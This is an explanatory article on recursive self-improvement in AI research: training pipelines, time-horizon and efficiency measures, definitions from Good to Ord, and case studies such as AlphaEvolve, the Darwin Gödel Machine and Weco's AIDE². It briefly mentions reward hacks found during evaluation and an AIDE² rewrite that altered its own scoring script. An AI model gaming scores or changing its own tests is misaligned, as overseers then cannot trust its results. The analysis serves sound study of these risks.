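# Recursive self-improvement in AI development and the speed at which AI systems change

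## How AI systems are built and replaced

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which can then contribute more to the next round. For decades it was a subject for theorists, but it now partly describes how the leading AI companies work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them. People still choose the goals and make the large decisions. How fast AI changes under this arrangement depends on how new models are made, what developers have to put into them, and how one defines speed.

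The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that produce text, including computer code and commands. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.

### From an idea to a working model

Building a frontier model takes engineering and research. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training, while researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and work out what to try next.

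Researchers first test ideas on small models, because trying every idea at full size would cost far too much. To test a better way of filtering the training text, or a change to the architecture (the layout of the calculations inside the model), they train small models with and without the change, compare them and extrapolate to full size. Anthropic tests each new Claude model on a small version of this process. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

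The weakness of small experiments is that their results may not carry over to large training runs. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the architecture that all current frontier models use, which brings large gains in large runs but fairly small gains in small ones. A team that tested it only in small runs would have underestimated it.

Ideas that survive go into pretraining. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During pretraining, the model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and after each batch an automatic procedure adjusts the weights so that the predictions would have been slightly better. Thousands of chips do this in parallel, and a training run can take three months or more. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly, but it is not yet very good at following instructions or finishing a job.

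Some post-training teaches the model to imitate worked examples, but much of the recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training procedure shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. According to Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, got the first results that made it confident it could scale up this kind of training for reasoning in mid-2023, so that pretrained models would form their own chains of thought. The method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, which poses a problem for self-improvement. Developers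 can also post-train the same pretrained model repeatedly, so a new version does not have to wait for a new pretraining run.

A model alone only turns text into more text. To act as an agent, it needs a harness (also called a scaffold), which is ordinary software that gives the model tools and manages the exchange. The model writes a command, the harness executes it and returns the result, and this repeats until the job is finished or the budget runs out. A better harness can make the same model noticeably more capable, so a test score always measures the model and harness together.

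The developer then evaluates the model, and sometimes outsiders do too. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the process at METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Its staff try a model on a few practice tasks, pick a suitable harness and fix problems unrelated to the model's ability. They then launch six independent runs on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. These could in theory finish in a day, but the infrastructure breaks, and people have to check suspicious successes for "reward hacks", cases where the model got the score without doing the task. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, a considerable part of the time between some recent releases.

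Companies usually use a model internally before they sell it. Anthropic's chart of its own code output, for instance, marks internal access to Claude Mythos Preview separately from the model's release. Outsiders who watch only the releases therefore see an older state of affairs. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) gives one estimate of how fast Anthropic's models now improve relative to their earlier pace. It rises from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times when recent internal models are included. The increase is in the expected direction but small compared with the stated uncertainty, which runs from 1.3 to 3 times. People still make the decisions along the way, at least formally. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people at OpenAI still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

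### Labour, compute and data

Progress in AI has three main inputs. Research labour is the work of researchers and engineers, and now also of AI agents that do the same tasks. Compute is computing hardware and processing time on it. Data is what the model learns from.

Compute is the most versatile of these, since the same chips can train the next model, run small experiments or run finished models, which can themselves do research work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate on the order of ten trillion tokens (word fragments) a day, and that an AI agent uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that would fill a person's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's compute could do the work of about 20 million researchers, while frontier companies employ thousands of human researchers. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, and it assumes AI systems that match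 expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's.

Training data used to consist of internet text and demonstrations by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028. Developers have turned to synthetic data and to tasks that can be checked automatically, where the model generates its own attempts and learns from which ones succeed. This eases the data shortage in coding and mathematics but helps much less in biology, where the feedback may have to come from laboratory experiments.

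A developer can get more out of these inputs through advances in hardware or software. Hardware advances mean more chips or better ones. Software advances are improvements in the data, algorithms, code and working processes that turn a given stock of chips into capable models. Most of the argument about self-improvement concerns software because a company can use an improved model in its own research almost immediately, whereas better chips require manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

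### Algorithmic efficiency

The usual yardstick for software advances is algorithmic efficiency, which tracks how much compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. Take a company whose chips need three months to train a model of a certain ability. Its researchers then find a method that halves the compute required. The company can train an equally able model in six weeks. Or it can let the chips run for the full three months and get the model that the old method would have needed twice as many chips to produce in that time. In other words, the fixed stock of chips now trains the equivalent of a run twice as large:

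effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months, according to recent estimates that Chan and colleagues use in their modelling. At that rate, after a year the same chips could train the equivalent of a run about six times as large. This does not mean the resulting model would be six times as capable, because capability may not grow in proportion to the size of a run and there is no agreed unit for measuring it.

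Efficiency appears to be improving even faster for running finished models than for training them. The price of getting a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, partly because of better chips. For self-improvement, a company can use gains in training efficiency to build a more capable AI researcher, and gains in running efficiency to run more copies of the one it has.

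All such estimates of software progress come from years in which developers were also rapidly buying more compute. Some methods, including the transformer, improve efficiency mainly at large scale, so part of the apparent software progress may have depended on growing compute. In that case, efficiency would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing.

### Time horizon

Efficiency measures what a capability costs. For the capability itself, the most widely cited measure is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes half the time. To find it, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long the successful ones took. It runs the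 AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve for the chance of success:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is one half.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early in 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. This means it has an estimated 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled outsider 12 hours, if they are like METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The 12 hours refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long Opus 4.6 works alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people would. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded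 every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

Some jobs shorter than 12 hours are also unsuitable for handing over to AI. According to a note on the measure's limits by one of its creators (METR, 2026), some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by sight than for software, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

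The 12-hour figure is also imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Long tasks are scarce, and people have rarely been timed doing them. When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR has since added longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the best models now reach about a working week, though most of the human times behind that figure are also estimates.

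AI agents perform worse on real work inside the companies than benchmarks suggest. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), far less than a week-long benchmark horizon would imply. The investor Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the gap at a factor of 33 for OpenAI when the standard is 80% success. Naam extrapolates the benchmark figure from a different index of ability, so the exact factor deserves little weight. The direction of the gap is hard to dispute, because real work comes with unclear goals and a lot of background that the test tasks deliberately leave out.

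### Three things called speed

People who say that AI is moving fast may mean that new versions appear often (the release interval), that each version is much better than the last (the step size), or that some measure of capability doubles quickly (the doubling time). These don't always change together. A company that releases two models a year, each with double the horizon of the one before, makes about as much progress as it would with four releases that each added about 40%.

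Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and the estimated time horizon rose from about five hours to about 12. These point estimates imply a doubling every two months, compared with a little under two doublings a year from 2019 through 2025. But two models are too few to establish a rate, and the interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20, so it overlaps heavily with the interval for Opus 4.6.

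Release dates reflect commercial timing as well as technical progress, and the release interval can differ from the generation time, which is how long a company needs to get from one system to the improved system that takes over its work. The size of a step in time horizon depends on where it falls on the scale. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Doubling times are less sensitive to measurement error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how uncertainty about human completion times affects METR's results. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less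 than 10% in every variation. Training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months and time horizon about every 3.6 months, the figure Faisal gives for METR's latest data, but neither is the rate at which AI becomes twice as useful.

Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind these speeds. Now the models write training code, run experiments and monitor training runs. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in the 1960s that machines might one day design better machines. It is unclear how the release interval, the size of the improvement between releases and the doubling time will change when AI systems improve themselves.

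## What counts as recursive self-improvement

Good published the idea in 1965, in a passage of a few lines. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, quotes it and makes explicit a step that Good left out. Premise by premise, the argument runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
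3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. (This is the step Ord adds.)
5. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow mostly from the definition. They don't follow entirely, since a machine that designs better than any person might still be unable to design anything better than itself. But if people managed to build that machine, a better designer should be able to build one that is at least slightly better.

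The move from step 4 to step 5 is much weaker. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 20% better than itself, the successor manages a further 10%, the next one 5%, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, yet none is ever 50% better than the first. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection in economic terms, arguing that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a bottleneck holds up the loop.

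Good's argument also starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky dropped that requirement. He popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, plausibly coined it in 2001. His "seed AI" is a program that people design to understand and modify its own code. It can begin well below human ability in most respects, as long as it can make itself slightly better at improving itself. The difficulty therefore comes earlier than in Good's argument, because a seed AI has to keep finding improvements while it is still a mediocre programmer.

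The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, sets a stricter standard for improvement. The machine contains a formal description of its code, hardware and goal, and a program that searches for proofs. It makes a rewrite only when that program proves that the rewrite has higher expected utility (a better average result, as measured by the goal) than carrying on without it. The machine can rewrite any part of its code, including the proof-searching program. If the formal description is correct, no rewrite can lower the expected result.

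*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that such proofs are generally impractical. Nobody can prove that a new training method will produce a better programmer. Developers have to train the model and test it, and a test can be noisy or measure the wrong thing. The practical successors of the Gödel machine are therefore limited by how well a person or an automated system can judge the changes.

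### From a program to a research process

Seed AI and the Gödel machine are single programs that rewrite themselves. Today's language models don't work like that. A model cannot usefully go through its own weights line by line, and building its successor takes a company with large data centres, many researchers and months of training. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, therefore treats recursive self-improvement as a property of the whole research and development system, which may include people and laboratories. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly interprets Good's idea as feedback in technological development, which doesn't require a program that edits its own code.

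Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much of the work AI has to do. Ord's includes cases where humans do almost all the work and cases where AI does all of it. It also includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build new ones, whether the improvement accelerates explosively or soon stalls. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and said in June 2026, "We are not there yet." Everyday usage is closer to Ord's. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as AI systems helping to train their successors. After OpenAI published two pieces about it in one day, he suggested that it had become the company's "new AGI", a reference to artificial general intelligence, the older slogan for AI that matches people across the board.

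By Ord's definition, recursive self-improvement began years ago. Ord's examples include AI finding better procedures for training neural networks in 2016 and a more efficient way to multiply matrices in 2022. This definition is convenient for studying how the process behaves at different strengths, but it makes the question of whether the process has started almost meaningless. Cunningham and colleagues note that if a technology only has to contribute to its own improvement, the term could apply to almost any technology in human history.

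Anthropic's definition sets a clear threshold, but AI development could speed up a lot before anyone reaches it. A company whose AI did 95% of the research while people chose the directions would not meet the definition, but it might still be advancing several times faster than before.

Cunningham and colleagues ask two separate questions. The first is whether AI could make technical improvements as well and as cheaply as human researchers do. The second is whether progress would keep accelerating with no further growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute. The answers can differ, because AI could do all of the research while progress slowed down, if good ideas ran out fast enough. Most writers use "intelligence explosion" for any dramatic acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less, but Cunningham and colleagues reserve it for the extreme case in which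 capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

Researchers who build self-improving agents also require that the changes last. Under the definition in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026), an AI system must help modify itself, keep the modifications, and use the revised version for later work and further improvement. A chatbot that corrects its own draft doesn't qualify, because it improves only the draft. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) defines improvement as recursive when the means of improvement themselves improve. This excludes much useful automation, such as using AI to build a better video generator, which contributes nothing to the next round of research. Language models are unusual because the companies that sell them also use them in their own research.

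AI improvements can feed back into AI development through several routes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) discusses four pathways from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it describes as a system more capable than large organisations of people. The pathways are larger scale, new paradigms, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement, and all four can operate at once. For example, more efficient code makes it possible to run more copies of a model, which can form a larger collective that does research.

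AI models can also contribute to recursive self-improvement by generating synthetic training data. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models that reason at length are already creating better training data for their successors, because reasoning at length often produces better answers than responding immediately.

### What the published research covers

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves and by who checks the improvement. The largest group, 393 papers, covers improvement during use, where a model revises its answers or an agent builds up its own prompts, skills and memory. Another 340 cover training, where a model generates data or rewards that update its weights. In 318 papers, the system improves the evaluator, which is the test or judge that defines "better". Only 139 are about AI doing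 AI research, and the remaining 60 cover theory, limits and safety.

The second axis, which the survey calls loop closure, has three settings. A person may review each change. An automatic signal may approve the changes while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. Or the system may generate, approve and apply its own changes with no human review. Nearly all the papers describe the second setting.

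They also describe what the survey calls bounded self-refinement, in which a system improves by a fixed, external standard. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system can also change the standard or the process of improvement, and nothing external fixes either one. The difference matters because a system that can change its own standard can score higher without getting better. This fits the survey's main finding that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement where the checks are more reliable. Formal proof checkers rank highest, and a model's unaided judgment of its own work ranks lowest. Without outside feedback, language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse.

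The survey includes company work only where companies publish it, so it probably misses the most advanced loops. The counts are also approximate because the sorting relied on keyword rules and one person's corrections.

### Fast progress is not proof of a loop

These categories don't show whether a loop is strong enough to matter. Burtsev compares two effects of a small gain in AI's research ability. It makes later research more productive, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries, leaving harder ones. The ratio of the first effect to the second works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. Suppose a step forward raises later research productivity by 12% through better AI but lowers it by 10% because the remaining problems are harder. The ratio is 1.2, and the effect of an extra gain grows from one development cycle to the next. If better AI adds only 6%, the ratio is 0.6 and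 the effect fades.

In Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips or researchers speed up progress without changing this ratio. Rapid progress is therefore "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of recursive amplification. A company can progress quickly because it is spending heavily, and a company that has just crossed the threshold can progress at an ordinary pace for a while. On benchmarks, time horizons have been doubling faster, but Genewein and colleagues use an estimate that the compute in the largest training runs has also grown about fourfold a year for a decade. A rising benchmark curve alone can't show how much of the progress comes from self-improvement and how much from added compute.

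The model also separates autonomy from strength, which Anthropic's definition links. Strength depends on how much of AI's potential contribution survives testing and ends up in the successor. That share can be higher in a laboratory where people check and integrate AI's work efficiently than in a fully autonomous one whose results keep failing evaluation. Burtsev also shows that, because companies copy from each other, the industry as a whole could be above the threshold even if every company on its own is below it.

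*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a more direct check for a single experiment, called a swap test. Experimenters give the earlier and later versions of the improving system the same starting point and budget, then compare what they produce. A better final product isn't enough to show recursion, because a fixed procedure that runs for long enough can also deliver one. The audit covered 114 studies, of which 26 claimed to have produced a better improver. Of those 26, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared earlier and later improvers from identical starting points at matched budgets. Most published claims of recursion therefore rest on evidence that something got better, with little evidence about the improver itself.

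### Five cases

Autoresearch (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is the simplest of the five loops. An AI agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small language model, and the loop keeps each edit that improves the model's score on validation data, which is text held back from training. The small model improves but doesn't edit anything, and the agent that does the editing doesn't change. This is automated AI research, and it becomes recursive only if someone uses the findings to train the agent's successor.

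People also choose the score. Zhengyao Jiang, who works on similar loops at Weco AI, argued in a talk covered by AI Engineer (2026) that automating the search shifts engineers' work towards designing evaluations.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program, runs every version, and bases further proposals on the best ones. One target was a kernel, a small program that carries out a heavy calculation on the chips. This kernel multiplied matrices in Gemini's own training. Engineers picked the target, and AlphaEvolve evaluated the candidates with automatic tests and timing. Google DeepMind reported that the kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

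The faster kernel feeds back into AlphaEvolve only when Google runs AlphaEvolve with a later Gemini model that took slightly less time to train. The kernel itself does not make AlphaEvolve better at searching. This clearly fits Ord's definition, but the feedback is very weak because the kernel reduced training time by only 1%.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that modifies its own code, and the improved versions can make further improvements. It borrows Schmidhuber's idea of a self-rewriting program but tests each change instead of requiring a proof that it helps. Each new version attempts a benchmark of programming tasks, and working versions go into an archive from which the system picks versions to modify further. On one standard benchmark, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout, so all the gains came from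 changes to the harness around it.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's design assumes that an agent that is better at programming tasks is also better at rewriting itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, reports that agents with higher benchmark scores are not reliably the ones whose descendants improve most. In a control run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, the original agent made all the edits, and performance improved less. That is decent evidence that having agents rewrite themselves helped over the whole run, but it falls short of a swap test because the two runs soon had different agents to work on.

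Weco's AIDE² (2026) is the best documented of the five. In its inner loop, a research agent receives some code, a measurable target and a fixed budget, and edits the code to raise the score. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system keeps a rewrite only if it beats the best agent so far on data that the research agent never sees. Over eight days, the outer loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The final agent also matched or beat the production agent on four outside benchmarks, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any of those used to select rewrites. Of the two repeat runs, one accepted only two rewrites and the other only four.

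The rewrites changed the agent's harness. They gave the agent a better way to choose which solution to work on next and, on two of the benchmarks, made its prompts about 50 times shorter. One rewrite also fixed a scoring script that marked every test case as failed whenever one failed. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a good sign, since the loop repaired the evaluation when it might have exploited the bug. It was also a small case of a system altering its own test, and the same access would have allowed a harmful change.

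Weco's human-built agent, not the agent being improved, made all the rewrites in this run. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. This is a weaker condition than requiring the improved agent to do the editing. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) uses the stronger condition and does not count a system as self-improving if one agent does the task and a separate one improves it.

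Weco tested the stronger condition in what it calls an ignition test. An improved agent from the middle of the run took over the outer loop, and Weco compared it with the human-built agent from the same starting point, with three runs each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent reached its final level in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, but Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. More runs would have been prohibitively expensive. AIDE² therefore produced an agent that is better at research tasks and seems about as good as the human-built agent at improving research agents.

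The last case is a commercial model, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes as the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions to monitor and debug the training run, adapt the harness, diagnose test results and analyse data from early users. Early versions of a whole frontier model thus worked on later ones, but people assigned the tasks and decided what to do with the results. OpenAI did not estimate how much later or worse the model would have been without this help.

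OpenAI's system card for the same model, *GPT-5.3-Codex*, however, states that the model does not reach "High" capability on AI self-improvement. OpenAI sets that threshold at the level of a "performant mid-career research engineer", as quoted in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*. The two statements are compatible, because a tool can be instrumental in a project without being able to do an engineer's job.

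### From assistance to a closed loop

Several authors have proposed scales for recursive self-improvement. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) has seven milestones, and Anthropic's timeline runs from people writing all the code, through chatbots and coding agents, to agents that build and train models themselves. For the five cases, it is enough to ask how much of the improvement work the AI does and whether the improved version takes over that work.

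| Stage | Who does the improving | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Assistance | People run the project and hand separate tasks to AI | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Automated search | AI proposes and tests changes to a target that people chose, and the searching system stays the same | Autoresearch, AlphaEvolve |
| Improving a researcher | AI rewrites an AI research agent, but a different agent does the rewriting | AIDE², main run |
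| Self-application | The improved agent carries out the next round, with a model and tests that people supplied | Darwin Gödel Machine; AIDE², ignition test |
| Fully closed loop | AI sets the direction, trains its successor, judges the result and hands over the work | None of the five |

The order reflects autonomy, not importance. GPT-5.3-Codex is at the bottom, although its loop included a complete frontier model and a large company's research staff. The Darwin Gödel Machine is near the top, but it changed only the software around a model that someone else had trained. In these cases, the loops with the least human involvement also change the smallest part of the system. One project can also span several stages. In the virtual cell campaign, an automated loop searched for hours or days under a fixed harness, and a human team was in charge of rewriting the harness.

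The missing abilities are mostly forms of judgment. Yang, a researcher quoted in Der Spiegel (2026), does not consider today's practice genuine recursive self-improvement, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and AI is not good enough at evaluating its own results. Yang argues that the loop may stop after one round if a system can't tell whether its latest change was good. The survey of 1,250 papers distinguishes the technical problem of checking results, which better verifiers should help with, from the problem of choosing what is worth checking, which they do not solve.

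Weston and Foerster (2025) argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should build AI specifically to do research with humans, from the first idea to the experiment, so that the human researchers improve too. They consider this safer and easier to achieve than autonomous self-improvement.

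## How much of AI research AI systems now do

AI research automation, the share of AI development work that AI systems do, differs greatly between kinds of work at the leading AI companies. AI systems there write most of the code and run many of the experiments, while people choose most of the research questions.

OpenAI uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI to classify what its researchers ask agents to do. It has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. OpenAI points out that a failure in any part of the process can hold up the whole. Even if AI did all of the building, for example, the company could still be delayed while waiting for a decision about what to build.

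Almost all the measurements come from the companies themselves, and most end between May and August 2026. The figures were rising quickly, so they are probably higher now.

### Writing code

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. Before the coding agent Claude Code came out as a preview in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is also conservative because Anthropic cannot attribute every line that Claude writes, and because some of the remaining lines come from automatic code generators, not people.

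Claude's share of lines measures who wrote the code, not who decided what it should do. If an engineer described a change in two sentences, had Claude write 500 lines and sent it back twice for corrections, all 500 lines would count as Claude's. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, so most of what Claude writes adds to what engineers used to produce rather than replacing it. Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

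Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years to do the same work. That estimate is a poor measure of time saved, since no company would have paid someone to work on it for four years.

Anthropic checks whether the code works by having another copy of Claude judge each working session. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the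 computing cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while the same work would normally take two to three days.

A success rate from a Claude judge is weaker evidence than one from people or automatic tests, because the judge may miss the same errors as the agent. Engineers also change what they ask for as the models improve, so the sessions from May aren't directly comparable with those from the previous autumn. Anthropic has only its staff's opinions on whether other engineers can understand and build on Claude's code. The staff don't fully agree, but many think the code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by May.

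Claude also reviews every proposed code change before it is merged. Anthropic found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot's website. People review code too, and they have become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

Google has published less precise information. In a statement that Chan and colleagues quote, the company says its staff use AI in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task".

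### Running experiments

AI systems are now better than people at some kinds of experimental work, once someone has set the goal and decided how to measure it. The clearest case is Anthropic's test of how much an AI system can speed up a script that trains a small model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the script about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast, compared with 4 times for a skilled person.

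The size of the 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was. Engineers have already worked hard on the code for large training runs, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The human figure is for a day's work at most, so it isn't the limit of what a person could do. The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code.

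METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that gave a similar task to people working with AI. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Random assignment makes this better evidence than most, because the keenest or most skilled people could not all choose the better model. But the pilot used only one task, and it compared two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

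Published tests of this kind of work are becoming too easy for AI models. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

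In August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since it began counting in January 2025. The number rose along with the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but the company's compute also grew a lot over the same period. More compute would have allowed more experiments even without agents, and the figures don't separate the two causes.

Other changes at OpenAI are easier to attribute to the agents. Between January and August, researchers increasingly used agents for technical help and for monitoring runs, as well as for writing code. Posts declined over the year in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI does not think the questions moved to another channel run by people. Attendance also fell at the office hours some teams held for researchers whose experiments had broken, and one team stopped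 holding office hours.

Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still cannot complete some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can do in hours or days.

### Proposing experiments

An experiment Anthropic published in April 2026 went further, because AI agents had to come up with the ideas as well as test them. The agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. Safety researchers study it because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

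The problem comes with a convenient score. The floor is how well the weak supervisor does on its own. The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. A method's score is the share of the gap between them that it closes:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a method that got the strong model to 70% would have recovered half of the gap. Two human researchers worked on the real problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents recovered 97% by working in parallel, proposing and testing hypotheses, and sharing their findings. The agents ran for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 an hour.

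The agents worked far more hours than the two people did, so the comparison was not of equal effort. This matters less than it would between two human teams, given what an agent costs per hour. A more serious problem is that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys. A search that is very good at raising a score may be especially prone to finding methods that work only in the setting where they were scored. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment themselves within those limits.

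Chan and colleagues describe an automated AI pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. This is an early proof of concept, and workshops usually have lower acceptance standards than the main conference.

### Choosing directions

Research taste is judgment about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Much of it involves small decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude on these decisions using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude to investigate problems such as a training run that kept crashing. In each session, Anthropic found a point where the researcher's choice took the work off course for a while. It showed various Claude models only the session up to that point and asked what they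 would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice in 51% of 129 moments. In April 2026, Mythos Preview beat the researcher's choice in 64% of them, or about 17 more moments.

These percentages can't show that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, and almost any sensible alternative has a good chance of beating a bad choice. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, at which the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Researchers presumably choose well more often than they choose badly, so in ordinary work Claude's suggestion would usually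 be worse than the researcher's own choice. Claude's suggestions could still be useful to a researcher who can recognise the good ones.

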